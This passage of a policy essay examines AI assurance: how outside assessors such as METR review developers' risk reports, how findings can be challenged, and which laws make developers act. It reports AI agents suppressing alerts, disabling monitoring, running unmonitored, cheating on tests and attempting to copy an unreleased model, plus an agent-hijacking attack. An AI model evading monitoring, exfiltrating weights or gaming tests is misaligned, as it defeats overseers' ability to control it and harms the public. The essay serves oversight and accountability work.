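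How long a conclusion holds also depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because safeguards work, the finding holds as long as they keep working, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm, the next large improvement could invalidate the finding, perhaps within months. An assessor who agrees for the second reason should therefore state what level of model capability would change the assessor's conclusion.

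Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledged that their review was relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and its comments led only to minor changes. That veto arrangement was already out of date when the review appeared on 20 October. CNA reported that Anthropic had announced five days earlier that METR could publish assessments without its approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data and model design.

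METR reached another mixed conclusion in November, this time with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen both the private and public versions of Anthropic's report. It judged that the public version "overall understates" how fast Anthropic's work was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

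The public finding faithfully reports that Anthropic's public account was too reassuring, but not by how much, so it isn't much help to someone deciding how worried to be. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic's cuts that month removed the most important evidence, so METR could not publish its more detailed estimates. One sceptic complained that the accompanying report on Anthropic's research was "missing too much". METR did describe the redactions that mattered to its conclusions, so readers know that the figures are missing.

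### "Limited assurance" about Huawei

Engineers at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the Chinese company's equipment for weaknesses that could threaten British telephone networks. Huawei indirectly owned the centre, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). A government-led board supervised the work and advised the National Security Adviser. For years it also published annual reports on the findings, although the public could not see Huawei's code.

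In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18, the board could provide "only limited assurance" of this, according to its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*.

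An accountant would take "limited assurance" to mean that a light review found nothing wrong. The Huawei board meant almost the opposite, since its engineers had looked closely and their findings had reduced the board's confidence. AI assessors who borrow terms from accounting should say which meaning they intend, because a developer could otherwise present a warning like the board's as a routine pass.

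The phrase "limited assurance" also covered two different problems. Engineers had found poor practices in how Huawei wrote its software, and they could not confirm that the source code they examined was the code running on British networks. The first problem is a reason for an adverse opinion and the second for a disclaimer, but readers could not tell from the phrase how much of the board's doubt came from each. They also could not tell what the board thought had caused the defects. Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the board's fifth annual report had ruled out interference by the Chinese state, which many readers would otherwise have suspected.

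The board did better at separating the quality of the examination from the quality of the equipment. Its 2017–18 report found that the centre had done the technical work required of it, and that the board's concerns had come to light because the oversight was working properly. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, a summary of the 2020 report, shows the same contrast. Ernst & Young had no major concerns about the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and a government review found that the centre's technical ability had improved, but the board could still give only limited assurance about the equipment. AI assessors need to be just as clear. METR praised OpenAI for its openness during the Hugging Face investigation, and a developer could quote such praise as if it were about the safety of its models.

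The board repeated the phrase in successive reports, so readers who saw only the verdict could not tell whether Huawei's engineering was getting better or worse. A number would have helped, such as the share of products for which the centre could match the source code to the equipment in use. An assessor of AI monitoring could publish the share of unlogged sessions every quarter, counted the same way each time. If that share fell from 8% to 1%, the claim that monitoring covers all agents would still be false, but readers would know that coverage was improving.

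## How a finding can be challenged

If a report on a developer's monitoring says "the claim is false", the developer will want to reply. The engineer who built the monitor might too, or a company that the developer's agents have broken into. The sixth premise was that people can challenge errors and that findings lead to action. The first part of that premise requires somebody to answer the people who raise challenges.

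A challenge is a procedure for disputing a finding, its evidence or a redaction and receiving a reasoned answer. By contrast, an assessor may read a comment and ignore it, and may never see public criticism. Critics of the Hugging Face investigation raised serious objections, and the investigators responded to some of them, but no rule required them to respond. An appeal goes further than a challenge by taking the dispute to a body that can replace the finding with its own.

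AI assurance has plenty of comment and criticism and a few procedures that work like challenges, but no real appeals. The closest thing to an appeal may be a power held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the company's directors. The Trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The reviewer could disagree with the report but could not overturn it.

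### Who can dispute what

A challenger can dispute a finding's facts, method, inferences, scope or redactions. The table shows which dispute each type of challenger is best placed to raise.

| Challenger | Likely dispute | Workable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | A fact, such as an agent counted twice | Written corrections, with a public log of changes |
| The developer's staff | The scope, such as a launch tool nobody examined | A confidential statement to the assessor, or a published dissent |
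| Another assessor | A method, such as how the sample was drawn | Repeating part of the work with the same access |
| An outside researcher | An inference, such as from one model to the next | Replication on public models, with a written reply |
| An affected person or company | A redaction that hides what happened to them | Review by a cleared neutral |

Other pairings of challenger and objection need only small changes to the procedure. A developer that disputes an inference can publish a rebuttal next to the finding. Hugging Face, as the victim of an attack, could ask an assessor either to widen the scope of the assessment or to explain in writing why it won't. An outside researcher could challenge a redaction before the same neutral party that an affected company would use.

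Developers already comment on most drafts, and their comments can improve a report. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic's feedback on their October review led them to clarify some wording and improve some of their methods. But readers usually see only the final text. A log could list each original sentence, the change the developer requested, the reason and what the assessor did. Where the original sentence is confidential, the assessor could instead write "corrected a figure, conclusion unchanged". Readers would then notice if a developer had requested thirty small changes of tone, all in the same direction.

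A dissent lets someone disagree on the record without stopping publication. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers an odd precedent by including Claude's review of its misalignment section. Anthropic gave internal documents to the model, Mythos 5, and asked it to judge the report's honesty, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The review described the report as mostly candid, but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A full answer would also describe the incident or explain why the report omitted it.

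Anthropic trained this reviewer, so its dissent can't replace a person's. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts how David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, made his objections to the company's safety culture public when he resigned. If the reports had included a page for dissent, he could have used it while he still worked there.

Outside researchers can replicate some findings without confidential records. In one set of tests, METR found 19 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the earlier Opus 4.5. METR warned that it had used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating for the two models. A researcher could run both models on similar tasks, using the same setup and detection method, and publish the result. Work on public models would not show how many agents ran unmonitored inside a developer, so a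 challenge to that count needs a second assessor.

A large developer could overwhelm a six-person assessor with objections. Challengers should therefore have to identify the sentence they dispute and explain what evidence would correct it. The assessor could answer duplicates together and reject weak objections in a line or two, perhaps within 30 days. The finding should stay public while objections are pending, or a developer could suppress it by objecting repeatedly.

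### Objections in a safety case

A safety case breaks a claim into steps and attaches evidence to each, so an objector can point to the step that fails. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. A defeater of the monitoring claim might be direct evidence that an agent ran unmonitored. It might also be a reason to distrust the supporting evidence, such as an edited job log, or a reason why the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the conclusion.

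Suppose a developer argues that every agent session appears in its computing cluster's job log, that every session in the job log also appears in the monitor's log, and that the monitor therefore covers every agent. An engineer objects that some teams run agents on rented cloud machines, which the job log doesn't list. Until somebody answers the objection, the safety case should mark both the first claim and the conclusion as unsupported, even though the engineer hasn't shown that any agent ran unmonitored.

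The entry should also say what would settle the matter. Here the assessor asks the finance department for September's cloud bills, which the engineers can't edit. The bills list 2,000 rentals. The developer shows that 1,880 were for ordinary computing, but the other 120 ran agents, and the monitor has no log of any of them. The claim was therefore false for September, and the objection succeeds.

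The developer then blocks agents on rented machines unless they connect to the monitor. In December, the assessor checks November's bills and finds 90 rentals that ran agents, all of them in the monitor's log. Ten test agents launched from cloud accounts also appear there. The assessor closes the objection, but only for a narrower claim that covers the period since 1 November. According to the entry, the objection will reopen if the developer starts renting from another supplier.

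The developer could instead have narrowed its claim to agents on its own cluster, provided it also corrected what it had told the public. Some doubts will remain whatever it does. For example, an engineer might run an agent on a personal laptop, and the developer can only record this possibility in the safety case and explain how much harm such an agent could do.

The people who wrote the safety case shouldn't close objections to it, and outsiders should be able to add objections of their own. Otherwise, the developer can fill the record with objections it has already answered. It would also help to publish the number of open objections and the age of the oldest.

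METR noticed that Anthropic had dropped an assumption that could fail in this way. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report assumed that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, but the 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 didn't list this among the conditions for applying its conclusions to later models. METR wanted the assumption restored because a Claude model working inside another developer with weaker safeguards might have more opportunities for sabotage.

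### METR's reviews of March and May 2026

METR raised that objection in March 2026, and Anthropic's revision didn't resolve it. METR reviewed a report by Anthropic in March and again in May, and published its review in two versions. These documents are the most detailed public record so far of a dispute between an assessor and a developer.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) began with a draft that Anthropic shared on 11 February. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and sent Anthropic its own draft on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, which METR also reviewed. The May reviews concerned the section on automated research in Anthropic's broader February risk report. This time METR based its updated version on changes it expected Anthropic to make.

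METR graded each objection by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor objection was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one added meaningful uncertainty, and a critical one would probably have changed it. METR found no critical objections to either report. The table lists the main objections, all of which METR initially graded as significant.

| Review | METR's objection | What happened |
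|---|---|---|
| March | The argument about dangerous goals looked mainly at reinforcement learning, though other stages of training could also produce them | METR dropped it after Anthropic's revision |
| March | The report didn't say clearly which capabilities sabotage would require | METR dropped it after Anthropic's revision |
| March | The model may recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them | Still in dispute |
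| March | The report lacked thorough measurements of how well the model can reason without revealing it | Still in dispute |
| May | Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | METR dropped it because it expected a correction |
| May | The lowest survey answer covered any chance below 50% | Still in dispute |
| May | AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Still in dispute |

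Anthropic's March revision also resolved six minor issues. METR then fully agreed that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, but remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. It still accepted the main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident in that conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

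The May dispute was mostly about a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that none of them believed the model met this threshold. But five had at first given more worrying answers. When Anthropic followed up, four chose the lowest answer and the fifth never answered directly.

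The survey's lowest option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic could still have written that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR also thought the wording might encourage reassuring answers, since the survey was introduced as a main input to "ruling out" a higher risk level. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

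METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in May as well, but it did so because of outside evidence, including its own tests. Without that evidence, it would probably have graded some of the issues as critical.

The reviews gave Anthropic reasoned objections and showed readers which of them its March revision had resolved. They worked less well when Anthropic answered in private. METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped the objection, but readers don't know what the explanation was. In another exchange, Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability to sabotage work unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in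 the other experiments.

METR also disputed some redactions in the sabotage report. It thought that Anthropic could publish some information from one of the five redacted passages with little downside, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the redaction it attributed to "public safety reasons". Both points remained in the second version. Anthropic did not have to respond to any of this, and it could have vetoed all four documents. It used its redaction rights once, when METR reworded a minor issue in March to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor.

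The updated May review is the weakest record of the four, because METR removed two objections before Anthropic had published the corrections. A reader who saw only that version could think the public report was already accurate. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original, but leaving the two objections in the update and marking them "correction promised" would have been simpler.

METR's March recommendations are directly relevant to the monitoring claim. METR advised Anthropic to expand monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% to closer to 100%. A later assessor could easily follow this up by asking for the new percentage.

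Neither review could have caught the problem that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting intended only for Anthropic's staff had switched off both the filters and the logging, according to the iXBT article. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly malicious use. METR hadn't reviewed the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and an outsider would have had no reason to object to an undisclosed gap.

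### When the challenger cannot see the evidence

A challenger may know which conclusion to dispute but be unable to see the evidence for it. METR's November report on Anthropic's research found that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A sceptic who expects a shortage of computing chips to slow progress therefore can't tell whether, or how well, METR considered that shortage.

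British courts face a harsher version of this problem when the government relies on secret intelligence to deport someone or restrict their movements. The government can't safely show the person the evidence, and a judge who hears only one side may miss weaknesses in it. In 1997, after the government lost a case at the European Court of Human Rights, Parliament created special advocates for a new tribunal that hears such immigration cases. A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance, appointed by a government law officer, who sees the secret evidence and represents the person's interests in the closed part of the hearing. The advocate can argue for more disclosure and cross-examine the government's witnesses. Since 2013, courts have also been able to hold closed hearings in ordinary civil claims involving national security.

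The advocate can talk freely with the person only before seeing the secret evidence. After that, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to communicate with the person about the case, and the government can object to the proposed message. Suppose the secret evidence includes a claim that the person met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 March. The person may have been in hospital that day but doesn't know the date matters, and the advocate can't ask about it without permission. Asking for permission would show the government which part of its case the advocate hopes to attack.

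In 2011, most special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair. They also found it hard in practice to call their own expert witnesses. Defenders of the system reply that without it, a judge may see the evidence with nobody to contest it, or no court may be able to hear the case. In 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects with measures such as curfews, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively. Courts have since declined to apply that rule to every kind of closed hearing.

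In an AI version, a public body or another neutral party would need to appoint the advocate, because one chosen by the developer would have little credibility. The advocate would need technical skill, secure access to the records the assessor used, and help from experts with the same clearance. The advocate would also need someone to persuade. This could be the neutral panel proposed for redactions, which could hear the advocate's arguments and require the assessor to publish an answer.

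The advocate would invite objections from the public before opening the records, since the people affected by a finding on AI risk have no single lawyer. In the November case, METR and Anthropic would first have to publish a summary, perhaps saying which possible bottlenecks they had considered and how heavily the conclusion relied on each. The sceptic could then ask the advocate to check a particular assumption about chips. If the advocate later had a question for the sceptic, the panel could screen it for secrets without showing it to Anthropic. The advocate could also mix it with several unimportant questions, so that the sceptic couldn't tell which one reflected the evidence.

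A sceptic isn't facing deportation, as a person in court might be, so imperfect fairness is easier to accept. But an advocate's involvement can make a closed process look more rigorous than it is. The advocate should therefore be free to say publicly that the restrictions prevented a proper test of the evidence. Few people could do this work, so advocates should probably be used only for findings that could change what a government or a developer does.

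### Legal protection for testers

Challengers who use a public model to check a finding about its behaviour may need to provoke it into behaving badly, which the developer's terms of use may forbid. The developer could close their accounts or, in a serious dispute, sue them.

American law only partly protects these testers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows some private lawsuits. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a policy is easier to change than a law, and this one doesn't stop developers from suing. It is also unclear whether a test of a model's honesty would count as security research.

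American copyright law restricts bypassing the technical locks on software, but exempts some security research. In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend a further exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It thought that many of the researchers' difficulties had other causes, such as companies closing their accounts, which a new copyright exemption wouldn't reverse.

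Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers offer two safe harbours, one against lawsuits and one against account suspensions. A developer that cites tests of a public model as evidence of safety should offer both protections to anyone who wants to repeat those tests. It could reasonably require testers to stay away from other people's data and to report dangerous flaws privately first. An outside reviewer should decide whether a suspended tester broke those rules, because the developer might otherwise suspend researchers whose results it disliked.

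### Legal protection for staff

An engineer who knows that a monitoring claim is false can make a stronger challenge than almost any outsider, but has more to lose. California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a false monitoring claim might violate the act. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

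These protections have two gaps that matter for assurance. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who only maintains the cluster. They also apply only to reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues inside the company, and not to reports to outside assessors such as METR and Apollo. Similarly, a 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but not those who reveal it to an assessor.

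An engineer may have more legal protection when reporting a gap to the attorney general than to an on-site assessor, although the assessor could check it sooner. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals shows why this uncertainty could deter people from reporting. Legislators could add accredited assessors to the list of protected recipients. Until they do, a developer could promise in its agreement with an assessor to treat reports to the assessor like protected internal reports.

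The European Union's whistleblower rules protect contractors as well as employees, and since August 2026 they have covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees, so they would not have protected an outside contractor who noticed that the filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms were off. The EU rules also allow an outside organisation to run a company's internal reporting channel, so a developer could give that job to an independent body that works with its assessors.

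## Who must act on a finding

Part of the sixth premise was that findings lead to action, but a finding can withstand every challenge and still change nothing. If an assessor reports that 800 agent sessions ran unmonitored, somebody has to find out what those agents did and fix the gap in monitoring. If the developer is reluctant to do this, somebody else may have to insist.

### Four forms of accountability

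A duty to answer requires the developer to reply to a finding, with reasons, by a set date. The developer can meet this duty by explaining why it will do nothing. A duty to fix requires the developer to solve the problem, or to stop the activity until it has. A power to compel lets an authority outside the company demand records, order a change or shut a system down. Liability makes the developer pay for harm after it occurs. People call all four accountability, but a company can be subject to one without the others.

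Liability is least effective against near misses. If none of the 800 agents hurt anyone, nobody can claim damages, even though the next 800 might break into a hospital. An authority cannot use its power to compel if it never hears of the finding. A duty to answer requires little and gives readers something to check later, though it looks weak by comparison. For example, an assessor can test the claim "We will log every session by 1 March."

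### Where a finding can stop

Suppose an assessor at OpenAI finds the 800 sessions and discovers that in three of them an agent tried and failed to copy an unreleased model to a rented server.

Executives would hear about a finding first. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. But executives could treat gaps in a log as a routine engineering problem and never consult the group.

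The board's Safety and Security Committee can review such decisions. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025, the committee can require safeguards and stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Stopping a release would not stop these three agents, because they ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The committee would have to learn of the finding and then change how staff run agents. Transluce can bring the committee a dispute over access, but a right to bring it a dangerous finding directly would matter more.

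Directors also know that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute showed how hard it is for a board to overrule a popular chief executive, though it did not begin with an assessor's report.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make most such decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose a majority of the directors. It could replace directors who ignored a finding, but it can't order an engineer to switch anything off. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change its powers without the trustees' consent. If the trustees suspected that something was wrong, the Trust could act faster by using its right to request an outside review of a risk report.

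If both executives and directors do nothing, the finding may never reach a regulator. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the developer is the first to judge whether a failed attempt to copy a model counts as one. The state also accepts reports from the public, so the assessor could file one if its contract allowed.

| Who could act | What they could do | How the finding could stop there |
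|---|---|---|
| Executives | Pause the agents and close the gap | They treat it as routine and put it off |
| Board committee | Require a fix or stop a release | It hears only the executives' summary |
| Regulator | Demand records or sue | Nobody tells it, or the incident falls below a threshold |
| Court | Order changes and award money | The case takes years, or ends in a private settlement |

An assessor's contract could prevent most of the early failures by letting the assessor send any finding it considers urgent to the whole board committee on the same day it tells the executives. If the committee didn't reply within a week, the assessor could send the finding to a named public authority.

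### Who confirms that the fix works

Developers usually announce their own fixes. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, similarly puts developers in charge of repairs. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an internal team must make sure that "any issues are remediated", and a board committee must oversee this. The outside auditor assesses whether controls work, but the quoted text doesn't expressly give it the job of testing repairs afterward.

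A retest needs skill, as a 2025 case shows. US government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that they at first thought were useless to an attacker, because other protections stood in the way. According to OpenAI, they then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past those protections. Their attack worked about half the time, so an unrepaired product would resist ten attempts in a row less than once in a thousand trials. If the attack fails ten times in a row after a repair, the repair has almost certainly had an effect. But that shows only that this attack no longer works, so the tester should also try variations on it.

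Later changes can also undo a fix. Suppose staff keep changing the tools that launch agents, and each month there is a 5% chance that a change reopens the gap in monitoring. Even if the fix passed a test in January, there would be a 46% chance of the gap reopening within a year. So the assessor should rerun the original test, try other routes, and return unannounced some months later.

Under most present agreements, the assessor may leave before the developer finishes a repair. Apollo, for example, is due to leave OpenAI after four months. A developer that finishes a repair in the fifth month can truthfully say it acted on every recommendation, but nobody outside will know whether the repair worked. Contracts should include paid time for return visits, and the public finding should stay marked "open" until an outsider has confirmed the fix.

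### What binds developers in December 2026

Few of the rules now in force require a developer to respond to an outside finding.

| Rule | Status | Must the developer answer or fix? | Who can compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | It has promised to fix problems | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | It must follow its own published safety framework | The attorney general, in court |
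| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026, with duties starting later | No | The state can discipline auditors, but gains no power over developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | It must follow its own published safety framework | The state, in court |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | It must assess and reduce systemic risks | The European Commission |

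The Accord is the only agreement that the leading American developers accepted specifically as a promise of outside audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

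The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

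ITPro reported that OpenAI has linked its four outside assessors to its commitments under the Accord. If their work is enough, a company can provide the audit it promised through studies of one training run and a selection of tests. Under the Accord, the auditor's report also goes to the board committee, and the quoted text does not require anyone to publish it. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that in October Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, suggested a stronger arrangement in which auditors report to boards but officials can still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. None of the commitments announced in December gives officials that role.

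SB 53 has legal force but doesn't require an audit. Its most useful provision for assurance requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework promises that monitoring covers every agent, the assessor's 800 sessions are evidence of a violation, which can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Unfortunately, this gives developers a reason to promise less. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries can alert officials, but the public can't see them because the California Legislature made them confidential and exempted them from public records requests.

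The two newer Californian laws regulate auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may conduct a "covered" audit, which checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that each audit report must describe its limits and the remedies for any deficiencies it identifies. But the auditor gives this report to the company it audited, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

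SB 813 lets the state designate especially qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one. In 2024 the California Legislature passed a stricter bill that would have required a yearly outside audit and given the attorney general access to the unredacted report, but the governor vetoed it. California now requires independent audits for one kind of AI product, companion chatbots. Their operators must commission audits of child safety under a law signed the day after SB 813, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

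Governor Gavin Newsom seems to have thought the new laws were too slow. On 18 September he brought several deadlines forward into 2027 and asked experts to advise by 16 November on placing verification organizations inside developers and extending incident reports to cover loss of control. That extension would matter a great deal because OpenAI's 2026 incidents fell below the existing threshold.

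New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The Commission's powers are weakest over internal use, because the Act is mainly about models on the European market. Lawyers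 could argue for years about whether it covers agents that run only on an unreleased model in California.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit is the clearest example so far of a public authority trying to make a developer change how it handles its internal agents.

The 31-page complaint claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company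 had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. But Bonta, who can issue subpoenas and had served one on OpenAI in October, obtained a count across the company, while METR and Redwood studied one incident within dates that OpenAI chose.

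OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and the "detailed technical and independent reports" it had published. So a developer can use an outside assessment in its defence even if the assessor criticised the developer. The court will have to notice that the assessors did not examine OpenAI's safeguards.

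The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, that would come to $200,000 each, a small sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The state also wants an order changing OpenAI's practices and the profits from any misconduct, and these requests matter more. The outcome of the nuisance claim is hard to predict. California's courts accepted one against makers of lead paint, but a California judge rejected one against opioid makers in 2021.

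When the case was first reported, no court had ruled on either claim, and a final decision could easily take years. By then OpenAI will have replaced the models and probably the monitor. The suit could still force the public release of records, and a settlement could require an outside monitor with access that no voluntary agreement has given.

### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin on 23 July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a draft released in June, which Broadband Breakfast described in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under the draft, licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would check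 every six months whether developers followed their safety plans, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

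Judged only by what happens to an assessor's finding, the draft's full-access audits and daily fines would be a large improvement on SB 53, which requires no audit. But the draft's audit rules would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. In the meantime, states would have lost the chance to fix whatever the audits missed. A federal minimum that states could exceed would preserve that chance.

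*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November. It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, unless it becomes law first. Democrats won large majorities for that Congress, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects an override to be hard for a strong bill, though he sees signs of enough support for mandatory incident reports.

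Amodei's November plan goes further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because it would let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they obeyed every rule, and states could pass stricter laws, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

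Some critics worried about who would hold power under the plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had proposed a kill switch without explaining who would check the officials controlling it, and that big companies would end up writing the rules. Others thought the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

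Le Pogam's first point is a good reason to limit the power to stop a model, and ordinary limits are available. An emergency order could expire after 30 days unless a court extended it, and the law could require the agency to publish its reasons. The danger that incumbents write the rules is harder to remove. Exempting small companies would help, but Anthropic would still have more influence than most over what counts as an adequate safeguard. Casar's ban would make many of these findings unnecessary, although someone would still have to check that developers were obeying it.

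### Three systems with a record

Other industries have already tried different ways of making companies respond to audits.

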